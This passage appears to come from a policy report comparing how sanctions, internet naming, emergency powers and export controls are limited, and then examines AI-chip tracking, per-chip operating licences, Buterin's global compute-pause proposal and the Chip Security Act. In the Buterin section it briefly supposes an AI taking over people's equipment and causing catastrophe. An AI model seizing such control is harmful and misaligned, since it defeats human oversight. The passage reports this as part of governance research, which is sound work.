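The United States had more success with payments. In October 2025 it sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, and within weeks several Indian refiners that had been buying Russian oil freely cut their purchases. The refiners could find other ships, but losing their banks' access to dollars was too great a risk.

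The lack of a hub therefore protected the oil trade itself but not the services it depends on. A market with thousands of sellers is still vulnerable to coercion if the same few banks handle all the sellers' payments.

### Why Russia kept its place on the internet

The internet's naming system has a much clearer hub than oil does. When someone types an address ending in .ru, a computer called a resolver finds the servers that keep the list of .ru names by checking the root, a master list of every ending, such as .com, .de and .ru. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, manages the root. If ICANN deleted the entry for .ru, resolvers around the world would stop being able to find .ru addresses within about two days, as their stored copies of the entry expired.

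The United States once had more direct authority over this list. Farrell and Newman recount that in the 1990s the internet pioneer Jon Postel planned an international body to run the naming system, and the US government threatened him with criminal sanctions if he went ahead. The government instead gave the job to ICANN, under a contract with the Commerce Department that effectively gave the United States a veto. Officials meant the veto mainly to stop other governments from taking over the system, and they never used it to remove a country.

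American officials had practical reasons not to use their control over the internet's domain name system as a weapon. American companies dominated the internet and earned money wherever it was open. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet spread democracy, and they could hardly ask other governments to leave it alone while using it against their enemies. In 2005 the EU seemed ready to side with governments that wanted an international organisation to take over the system. Pressure for a change returned in 2012 and grew after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. The Obama administration let the government's contract with ICANN, the organisation that manages the system, end on 1 October 2016.

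ICANN's independence was tested on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, when Ukraine's government asked it to revoke .ru and two other Russian domain endings and to shut down the root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March. He replied that the organisation existed to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone or impose sanctions.

There is little evidence that ICANN refused because the US government had given up its oversight in 2016. Washington did not want Russia cut off either. In April 2022 the Treasury issued a general licence exempting many internet services from its Russian sanctions, partly so that Russians could still read foreign news. ICANN turned down a government that had no power over it and whose request lacked American support. It is still a Californian corporation, and nobody knows how it would respond to a direct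 American order.

American courts have already refused a similar request. Victims of terrorist attacks who had won damages against Iran tried to collect by seizing its internet domain, .ir. The US government backed ICANN in opposing the seizure, and in August 2016 a federal appeals court refused to allow it because it would harm too many people who had nothing to do with the attacks.

The American government has been less restrained with individual addresses. In June 2021 it seized 33 websites belonging to an Iranian state broadcasting group, including the .com address of the channel Press TV. An American company runs the .com registry, so a court order was enough to seize that address. Press TV carried on at its .ir address. Deleting .ir would have affected a whole population rather than one broadcaster, and would have given every other government a reason to set up its own root.

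### SWIFT's promise of 2014

On 6 October 2014, SWIFT made a promise much like ICANN's. Campaigners had called on it to disconnect Israel, and the European Parliament had asked the EU to consider disconnecting Russia. SWIFT said it regretted the pressure and would not cut off institutions on its own initiative for political reasons. It still takes this position.

SWIFT kept its promise in 2014, when the campaigners and the Parliament could not enforce their demands and the EU's governments did not want a disconnection. It broke the promise in 2018, when it suspended Iranian banks that European law still allowed it to serve. SWIFT had the same rules and the same legal home in both years. The difference was that the 2018 demand came from a government that could seriously harm it.

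A network operator's neutrality can therefore protect a target from campaigners, parliaments without executive power and weaker states. But it offers little protection from a government with leverage over the operator, unless that government also prefers to leave the network alone.

### How renewal votes gave Hungary leverage

EU sanctions expire unless member governments renew them unanimously, every six months for most of the measures against Russia and every twelve months for many others. A single government can therefore end the measures for all 27 by refusing to renew them.

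This limit did not end the economic sanctions on Russia between 2015 and 2025, although on paper it is one of the strictest on any of the powers described so far. Governments renewed the sanctions more than twenty times in that period. Several of them disliked the sanctions, but none wanted to be responsible for ending them.

Hungary has used its vote on EU sanctions against Russia to win concessions. In January 2025 it held up their renewal until days before the deadline, then agreed after the European Commission issued a statement on protecting energy supplies. In March, when the asset freezes on individual Russians and companies came up for renewal, Hungary demanded the removal of several names. The other governments dropped four people, including Russia's sports minister, and renewed the measures against more than 2,000 other people and organisations.

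These were small concessions. A threat to end all the sanctions is so large that a government can hardly carry it out, especially if it depends on EU money and goodwill. But the danger grew with the value of what might lapse. By late 2025 the EU was discussing a loan to Ukraine backed by the Russian central bank's frozen reserves, worth about €210 billion. Most of the money was at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. If one government had blocked a renewal, Russia could have reclaimed reserves that the EU had already pledged.

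### The freeze that no longer needs a vote

On 12 December 2025 the EU removed that risk by changing the legal basis of the freeze to Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets governments take measures "appropriate to the economic situation" without unanimity. The Associated Press reported that the EU wanted to stop Hungary and Slovakia from blocking the use of the money for Ukraine.

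A measure under Article 122 needs a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking one takes at least four governments representing more than 35%. Hungary and Slovakia together represent about 3%. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta also had misgivings about the procedure, but all six together represent only about 21%.

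The change also means that the freeze now continues if governments cannot agree. Previously it ended unless all 27 voted to continue it, whereas ending it now requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of a qualified majority. According to Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025), Russia must first stop its war, pay Ukraine enough reparations for it to rebuild without economic harm to the EU, and no longer pose a serious economic risk to the EU.

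The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) describes the freeze on Russia's reserves as temporary and reversible. It justifies using an economic power by listing what the war has cost Europe, including more than €365 billion governments spent cushioning high energy prices. The Council argues that if Russia got its reserves back, it would spend them on the war and on sabotage inside the EU, which would further damage the European economy.

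*From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) objects that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy, for which the treaties require unanimity. The objection is serious because almost any war or hostile government harms trade and growth, so the EU's reasoning could turn most sanctions into economic measures. But the costs were real, and the EU had already used Article 122 for the energy crisis. Kreilinger counts six regulations based on Article 122 in 2022 and 2023, after five in the previous twelve years.

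Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly asked for the minutes to record that the decision should not become a precedent. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the decision unlawful. A week later, EU leaders decided to finance Ukraine with €90 billion of ordinary EU borrowing instead of the reserves. Any member state could still veto borrowing against the EU budget, and the leaders secured unanimity by sparing Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic any share of the cost.

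The bank disconnections and most other sanctions on Russia stayed under the old procedure, which required every EU government to vote for renewal. The EU had followed that procedure as long as they all did, but bypassed it for the one measure it considered too important to lose.

### An emergency that dates from 1979

American sanctions can also expire. Those imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) depend on a national emergency, which ends after a year under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 unless the president publishes a notice continuing it.

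Presidents decide for themselves whether to keep these powers, and renewing them takes a short notice in the Federal Register. In September 2025, about 60% of all the emergencies declared under IEEPA were still in force. The oldest, which President Carter declared over Iran on 14 November 1979, has lasted more than 46 years. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 partly because an emergency that President Roosevelt declared in 1933 was still in force. The Iran emergency has now lasted longer than that one, which lost its legal effect in 1978 after 45 years.

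Congress had intended to supervise these decisions. Under the act, a vote of both chambers was originally enough to end an emergency. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress could not overrule the executive without giving the president a chance to veto. Since then, ending an emergency against a president's wishes has required two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. The act also requires both chambers to consider each emergency every six months, but Congress ignored this for decades.

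When an emergency ends, it is usually because a president has changed policy. President George H. W. Bush lifted the South Africa emergency in 1991 as apartheid was being dismantled, and President Trump revoked the Syria emergency in 2025 after the country's government fell. An emergency can also outlast the measures it was declared for. In early 2026, Trump used one to threaten tariffs on countries that supplied Cuba with oil. When those tariffs became unlawful, he dropped them but kept the emergency, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

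### When an expiry date did end something

An expiry date does little to limit a power when another statute can do the same job. The Export Administration Act of 1979, the legal basis for American export controls, expired in 2001 because Congress had not renewed it. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that presidents kept the controls going under IEEPA, a law meant for emergencies, until 2018, when Congress passed a new export control law with no expiry date.

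By contrast, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, an American surveillance power, lapsed in March 2020 when the House and Senate could not agree on terms for renewing it, and Congress did not bring it back. Passed after the attacks of September 2001, it let investigators demand business records, and for years the National Security Agency used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Renewal required new legislation, and by 2020 many members of both parties distrusted the power because it had been used on their own voters. This fits Farrell and Newman's point that citizens fear a government will turn its new powers on them, a fear few voters have about a freeze on a foreign bank.

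An expiry date can even lead governments to use a power sooner. The snapback procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran was due to expire on 18 October 2025. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered it seven weeks earlier. They had other reasons to act, but they would have lost the option if they had waited two months.

### Bank Mellat won in court and stayed frozen

Bank Mellat, one of Iran's largest commercial banks, won challenges to the sanctions against it in two courts. In October 2009 the British Treasury had ordered the UK's financial firms to stop all business with the bank, saying it had served companies involved in Iran's nuclear programme. In June 2013 the UK Supreme Court struck down the order by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that any Iranian bank might unknowingly finance the nuclear programme, and that the Treasury had not justified singling out this one.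 A larger majority held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before issuing the order.

By then the British order had expired, and an EU asset freeze had replaced it in July 2010. Because Bank Mellat was on the EU's list, it also lost its SWIFT connection in March 2012. The EU's General Court annulled the listing in January 2013, finding that the evidence and the reasons given to the bank were inadequate. But the freeze stayed in place for almost three more years while the member governments appealed. They lost in February 2016, a month after the nuclear deal had taken the bank off the list.

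Other Iranian companies found that even a final court victory might not last. The EU's General Court annulled the sanctions listing of Iran's state shipping line in September 2013, but the EU listed the company again on new grounds two months later.

The judgments still had some effect. The British government settled Bank Mellat's claim for damages in 2019, and the EU learned that it needed evidence it was willing to show a judge. But the courts took years, and a bank loses most of its foreign business in the first weeks of a freeze.

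### A program that nobody owned

American judges are usually reluctant to question sanctions, but in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority under IEEPA by sanctioning Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixed many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders could not trace it. The Treasury had imposed the sanctions in 2022 after North Korean hackers used the service to launder stolen money.

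IEEPA allows the president to block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that some of Tornado Cash's programs were not property, because nobody owned them and even their developers could not change them or switch them off. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The ruling depended on both the wording of the law and how the service worked. SWIFT has a head office and staff who can carry out an order, but these programs had no operator. It also mattered that the plaintiffs were American users of the service, backed by Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange. They had lawyers, money and constitutional rights, which a blocked bank in a hostile country finds harder to bring to an American court.

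### What the tariff ruling took away

The government's most expensive defeat over IEEPA came in lawsuits by American importers. In February 2025 President Trump used the act to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China over illegal drugs, and in April he used it to impose tariffs of at least 10% on nearly every trading partner over the trade deficit. No earlier president had used it for tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs.

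The dispute was over two words in IEEPA, which lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the majority reasoned that regulating something does not ordinarily mean taxing it, and that the government could not point to any other statute in which the power to regulate included a power to tax. None of the eight other verbs in the same sentence of the act, such as "block", "nullify" and "prohibit", involves raising money.

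The government replied that a president who may ban an import altogether must be able to take the milder step of taxing it. This is a reasonable argument about severity, since most importers would prefer a 10% tariff to a ban. The majority answered that a tariff differs in kind from the act's other powers because it raises revenue, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The three dissenting justices considered tariffs an ordinary way to regulate imports.

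Six justices agreed on the result, but only three relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for executive actions of great economic or political importance. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute's words was enough to decide the case. The ruling is therefore a weak basis for challenging other broad uses of IEEPA.

The judgment was reassuring to the government on sanctions. The majority described the act's other verbs as covering what a president might do "in sanctioning foreign actors". Justice Jackson added that Congress had intended the act as a power to freeze and control foreign property. Freezing a bank's assets is much closer to what the court thought Congress intended than taxing imports is.

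The tariffs had by then been in force for most of a year. Lower courts had ruled against them in 2025 but let the government keep collecting them while it appealed. By mid-July 2026 the government had refunded $81 billion, according to China Daily's *US government refunds $81b in illegal tariffs* (2026). Those importers waited much less time than Bank Mellat, which did not get a settlement until 2019.

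Trump replaced the tariffs almost immediately. He first used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a tariff of up to 15% for 150 days to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems. The government's lawyers had earlier told an appeals court that this section had no "obvious application" to trade deficits. Only Congress could extend these tariffs past 24 July, and it was unlikely to do so shortly before an election (Wiseman 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*).

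On that day the administration began charging tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on goods from dozens of economies under Section 301 of the same act (Xinhua, *U.S. to impose new tariffs under Section 301 investigations*, 2026). Section 301 allows tariffs on countries that treat American trade unfairly. In *Liberation Day 2.0?* (2026), Seth called the new tariffs "forced labour" duties and expected them to cause less of a shock than the original ones.

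The ruling took away the president's freedom to set any tariff rate on any country overnight, though it did not end high tariffs. Section 122 has a maximum rate and a time limit, and Section 301 requires a finding against each country. Sudden threats, like the extra 100% tariff on China in October 2025, are now harder to carry out. For a government that uses tariffs to bargain, losing that speed matters more than losing a few percentage points on the rate.

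### Do control lists always grow?

Governments often promise to use a power only for a narrow purpose. CoCom, which ran the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc from 1949, is the longest test of such a promise in export controls. Its members wanted to withhold technology with military uses and allow other trade.

Lind and Mastanduno find that the list of forbidden goods tended to grow, and that enforcement weakened as it did. They give three reasons for the growth. First, civilian and military technology overlap, and in the 1970s American officials began trying to control manufacturing know-how as well as finished products. Second, presidents used the controls to punish Soviet behaviour that had little to do with the technology, such as the trial of a dissident. Third, no official wanted to be blamed for a sale that later helped the Soviet army. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, members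 of Congress were furious that Soviet troops had arrived in trucks from a factory with Western equipment. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

A longer list gave companies and governments more reasons to cheat. In the 1970s members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. In the best-known violation, the Japanese company Toshiba and a Norwegian state firm sold the Soviet Union milling machines that it used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused at first, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar machines. The Pentagon estimated that Soviet acquisitions helped cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years a decade later.

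There is a good case against this reading, some of it in the study itself. Lind and Mastanduno accept that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it kept to a narrow embargo. They cite Philip Hanson, a specialist on the Soviet economy, who concluded that the controls were "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. CoCom also made large cuts to its list in 1954 and 1958, mainly because Britain and other European members wanted more trade, and it closed in 1994.

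Officials trying to keep technology from the Soviet army saw the thousands of exceptions each year as a sign that the system was failing. The exceptions can also be read as evidence that the allies were keeping the controls from spreading to ordinary trade. The allies' resistance was clearest in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and President Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months.

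CoCom is also only one example, and the recent controls on China do not fit the pattern neatly. Lind and Mastanduno point to repeated expansions since 2022, but several of these closed loopholes that companies had found in earlier rules. Closing loopholes is different from finding new uses for the controls. Since the study appeared, Washington has also loosened the controls by suspending its rule on subsidiaries and allowing some sales of better chips, though it did so in bargaining with China and not because a narrow mandate restrained it.

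A stated purpose probably does not limit a power by itself. CoCom's list shrank when Washington needed its allies' cooperation and they insisted on cuts, and it grew when Washington was alarmed enough to overcome their resistance.

### Who had to agree, and what else was available

Almost every power in this comparison had some formal limit. Expiry rules are the easiest to compare because they specify who must agree for a power to continue.

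| Power | Who must agree to keep it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency over Iran | The president, every year | Renewed every year since 1980 |
| EU economic sanctions on Russia | All member governments, every six months | Renewed each time from 2015 to 2025, sometimes after concessions |
| US export control law of 1979 | Congress | Lapsed in 2001, but controls continued under IEEPA |
| Section 122 tariffs | Congress, after 150 days | Lapsed in July 2026 and gave way to Section 301 tariffs |
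| Section 215 surveillance | Congress and the president | Lapsed in 2020 and did not return |
| EU freeze on Russian reserves since December 2025 | Nobody | Continues by default |

Renewal requirements did little to restrain a power when the official who used it also decided whether to renew it. They did more when someone with different interests made that decision, such as Hungary's government or a divided Congress. Even then, governments usually looked for another law that would let them do much the same thing. Of the powers in the table, only Section 215 ended without an obvious replacement. Governments could also get around court rulings, as the EU could by listing the Iranian shipping line again and Trump could by turning to the Trade Act.

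How much a target risked by resisting also mattered. American importers and cryptocurrency users could sue without risking much, and they won something of value. A bank that fights the US Treasury can lose its access to dollars before a judge hears the case, which is why BNP Paribas settled. SWIFT faced a similar choice in 2018 and complied.

A government's own interest in leaving a network alone has been the most effective limit. It protected Russia's internet addresses in 2022, and it protected Russia's banks from disconnection in 2014, when Europe needed them to pay for gas. But that interest can disappear quickly. Russian banks were disconnected after the invasion, and no court or expiry date had protected them in the meantime.

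The European Commission must carry out the first formal review of the EU's freeze on Russia's reserves by 31 December 2026. Under the old rules, a disagreement among governments at that point could have released the money, but now the money would stay frozen.

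## What is a chip-authorization key, and does anything like it exist?

A chip-authorization key is a cryptographic permission that a chip must receive periodically to keep running. Whoever issued the keys could turn off a chip by withholding them. The United States now controls AI chips mainly when they are exported. Once a chip is running in a data centre abroad, American officials can punish its owner or refuse to license more chips, but they cannot turn it off.

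No AI chip on sale is publicly known to need such a key. Nvidia has software that reports where its chips are, and Congress is close to passing a law on tracking exported chips. Politicians and regulators often discuss tracking and shutdown together, although a system can track chips without being able to shut them down.

### Finding a chip and stopping it

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 10,000 advanced chips, and someone later smuggles 2,000 of them to Shenzhen.

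Location verification could reveal the move. An inspector might count the chips, a trusted company might have to attest that it still has them all, or the chips might respond to signals from a nearby server. The manufacturer or the Commerce Department would learn that 2,000 chips were missing and could cut off the data centre's future supplies, but the chips in Shenzhen would keep running.

If each chip needed its own operating licence, the issuer could stop the 2,000 smuggled chips by refusing to renew their licences, and keep renewing the licences of the other 8,000.

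A single signature that authorises all chips at once is useless against smuggling because it cannot target the smuggled chips. Withholding it would stop every chip that relied on it, including the 8,000 in Malaysia and those in the United States. Its purpose is to slow AI development everywhere in an emergency.

| System | Who issues or runs it? | What can they see? | What can they stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
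| Location verification | The manufacturer, auditors or a regulator | Roughly where each chip is, and often who has it | Nothing directly |
| Operating licence for each chip | A manufacturer, a regulator or countries acting together | Which chips ask for renewal | Any chip they choose |
| One signature for all chips | International bodies acting together | Nothing about individual chips | All the chips at once, or none |

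In Farrell and Newman's terms, location verification offers only the panopticon effect (gathering information), the single signature offers only the chokepoint effect (cutting off access), and the chip-by-chip licence could offer both.

Location verification by signal uses a message's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a signed reply two milliseconds later, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because a busy network can also delay a reply from nearby.

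The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined the cost and value of such methods in *Tracking AI Chips*. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centres in the same city it is in.

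### How an operating licence would work

In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed putting a security module on each AI chip in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report published by CNAS, a Washington defence-policy think tank. The module would let the chip work normally only while it held a valid licence. A regulator or the manufacturer would renew the licence periodically, and could refuse if the chip had been smuggled or its owner had broken the conditions of sale.

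They argued that much of the technology was already in use. An iPhone, for example, checks a cryptographic signature before it installs an app. But they thought engineers would have to make these features much more secure before governments could rely on them against determined opponents, and recommended starting with research and incentives.

Companies already sell products that work in a similar way for commercial reasons. Nvidia's software for sharing one graphics processor (GPU) among several users has to renew its licence regularly, and performance drops if it cannot. But customers agree to this when they buy the software, and the chip still works without it.

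*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how to build the check into the chip's own circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block would check for current authorization separately, and the chip's calculations would fail if blocks stopped working. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100.

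Each block would go through the same four steps.

1. **Request.** The block generates a random number that it has not used before, called a nonce, and sends it to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
2. **Signature.** If the authorizer approves, it signs that number with a private key that it keeps elsewhere. The result is a licence that answers this request and no other.
3. **Verification.** The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. A public key can confirm a signature but cannot create one. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
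4. **Expiry.** The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job until a new licence arrives.

The chip stops when its allowance runs out; the authorizer never sends an "off" command. Petrie chose expiry because nobody can reliably send a command to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. The allowance measures work rather than time, so a chip running at half speed would use it up half as fast. It also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data centre recovering from a power cut would need new licences before it could compute anything.

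Chips would need too many licences for officials to consider requests one at a time. One of Petrie's calculations assumes two licences per block per day. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, a million chips would need 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. Computers can sign licences that quickly, but officials would have to decide in advance which owners qualified and let software apply the decision.

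The request does not have to reveal where the chip is or what it is computing, and a request containing only a random number would not identify the chip. But an issuer that wanted to approve some chips and refuse others would have to know which chip sent each request. It would also need a register of chips and their owners, which the cryptography does not provide.

Petrie does not specify who would issue the licences, but mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement as possibilities. The design could require several parties to approve each licence. It is still only a design, and no manufacturer has announced a chip that uses it. Petrie had earlier proposed a less secure version in firmware (the built-in software that runs a chip's basic functions). That version would be quicker to introduce because it would use security hardware that chips already have.

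### Buterin's three signatures a week

In his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a single authorization for all chips. The name refers to his programme of speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. Critics had objected that superintelligent AI might be only about six years away, too soon for protective technologies to mature.

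Buterin's first answer was legal liability for the people who use AI and the companies that build or deploy it. He also suggested making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI took over their equipment and caused a catastrophe, so that they would secure it better. He offered the chip proposal only in case liability proved too weak. The goal would be the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to give humanity time to prepare.

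He mentioned registering AI hardware and verifying its location as simpler ways to support such a pause. The more advanced version had these conditions:

- It would apply to industrial-scale AI hardware and not to consumer devices.
- Each piece of hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received three out of three signatures once a week.
- The signatures would come from major international bodies, at least one of them not affiliated with any military.
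- The signatures would not be tied to a device, so the signers could not authorise one machine without authorising all the others.

The last condition is the main technical difference from Petrie's licence. Petrie's authorizer signs a number from one block, so the licence works only on that block, whereas Buterin's signers would issue the same three signatures to the whole world. Buterin added that the hardware could require a cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would make it harder to issue them privately to a favoured customer.

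Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one body could stop it by doing nothing, and all three would have to agree to start it again. This also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each body independently signed on time in 99.9% of weeks, the chance of at least one missed signature in a year would still be about 14% (1 − 0.999^156). A grace period would reduce the risk but also delay a deliberate pause.

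Buterin accepted that 1 to 10% of computing power would remain available during a pause. Removing the rest would mean putting kill switches in laptops or forcing harsh measures on small countries. He also argued that the ability to pause would burden developers little until someone used it.

The ability would take years to build up, however, because the proposal covers only new chips. Those already in data centres would run without signatures until their owners replaced them.

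### What Nvidia has built, and what it refuses to build

Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about remote shutdown before any law required chips to have even tracking. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain possible "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking exported chips and American experts who had called tracking and remote shutdown mature technologies. It did not publish evidence that the H20 contained either. Vietnam Star reported that Chinese officials also warned Nvidia against adding tracking features.

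Nvidia said publicly five days after the summons that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). It argued that any such feature would give hackers a way in. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read messages and turned out to have security flaws.

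Nvidia had commercial reasons to take this position, since Chinese customers would avoid a chip that Washington could disable. Its security argument still deserves weight, but parts of it concern secret backdoors, whereas an operating licence like Petrie's would be openly documented. Even so, every chip would contain an extra mechanism that could fail.

Nvidia has been more willing to build tracking. It introduced its Fleet Intelligence tool in 2025, and an earlier Nvidia post described its fleet-management software as opt-in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. The tool relies on server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia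 Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers to check that chips are still where they should be. The announcement gives neither Nvidia nor the government a way to switch off a chip that fails the check. But Nvidia could refuse to sell the customer more chips, which is a serious threat to a company whose business is renting them out.

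### How much smuggling is there?

In a 2025 study for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They had to rely on press reports, online sales offers and similar evidence.

Criminal cases provide firmer evidence, but of far fewer chips. Vietnam Star mentions Justice Department investigations into alleged rings that moved more than $160 million of Nvidia chips to China. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the middle estimate for 2024. Prosecutors may have found only a small part of the trade, or the estimate may be too high.

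In March 2026 prosecutors also indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment, which came a week before a House committee voted on the Chip Security Act, made the bill seem more urgent.

According to ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026), the Act's supporters also presented it as a response to a congressional report, which concluded that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used advanced Nvidia chips. That is weaker evidence of smuggling than the criminal cases, because Chinese companies could lawfully buy some powerful Nvidia chips before the United States tightened its rules. To prove smuggling, investigators would have to show which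 chips DeepSeek had and when it got them.

Senators from both parties also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 where Jensen Huang acknowledged the smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Two days earlier, House investigators had questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, Mollman reported.

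### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the bill in the House. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, in which individual votes are not counted. The committee may have held both kinds of vote, as committees sometimes do.

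The most detailed recent version is Huizenga's draft amendment to the House's defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated 28 June 2026 (Huizenga, 2026). It gives the Commerce Department a series of deadlines.

| Time after the Act becomes law | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Begin studying ways to verify whether someone has illegally diverted or accessed a chip |
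| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require a security mechanism for exported chips |
| Two years, then annually for three more years | Study whether to strengthen the mechanisms |

The first study must cover the costs of the mechanisms, possible incentives for industry to adopt them, and which mechanisms would detect smuggling without harming American technological leadership. Commerce must also consider whether to relax export controls for countries that receive chips with these mechanisms. If Commerce relaxed them, a foreign buyer might accept tracking in return for easier access to chips.

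In the bill, "security mechanism" includes periodic inspections, attestations by American or other reliable companies that keep secure control of the chips, and location checks based on signal delay. Commerce could require different methods for different countries and companies, so an American cloud provider in Germany might only have to attest that its chips were all there, while a new provider in Malaysia might have to install tracking software.

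The rules would apply to advanced chips designed or marketed for data centres, but not to ordinary central processors or to chips inside the United States. The duties would fall on companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, and not on a foundry such as TSMC unless it had also designed the chip.

Commerce could also record each exported chip's location and current user, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide that information. The Act would not create operating licences for individual chips, but an issuer of such licences would need a very similar register.

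Huizenga's June text is weaker in one respect than the version the committee approved in March. The March text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it. If Commerce did not want strict tracking, it could therefore limit its own duty by recommending something milder. It could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions applied, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

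Rehman, who has no legal training, also criticises the long deadlines and the word "periodic". Nuclear inspectors can arrive at random or at short notice, but the Act would allow inspections on a predictable schedule. The criticism of the wording is fair, though Commerce could still require unannounced inspections in its regulations.

### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, later said in an interview with *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's technical staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He admitted that they had put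 nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical. But two and a half weeks after his interview, Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to use its own location tool, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The industry can still object that nobody has tested tracking at the scale the Act would require, and a tool that covers 100,000 chips does not settle that.

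The bill now addresses other objections, which may have prompted the changes. The June text does not direct Commerce to require new hardware for location checks, and it requires the department to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when considering stronger mechanisms. It also requires flexibility for countries whose privacy laws restrict data sharing.

### Does the Act rule out a kill switch?

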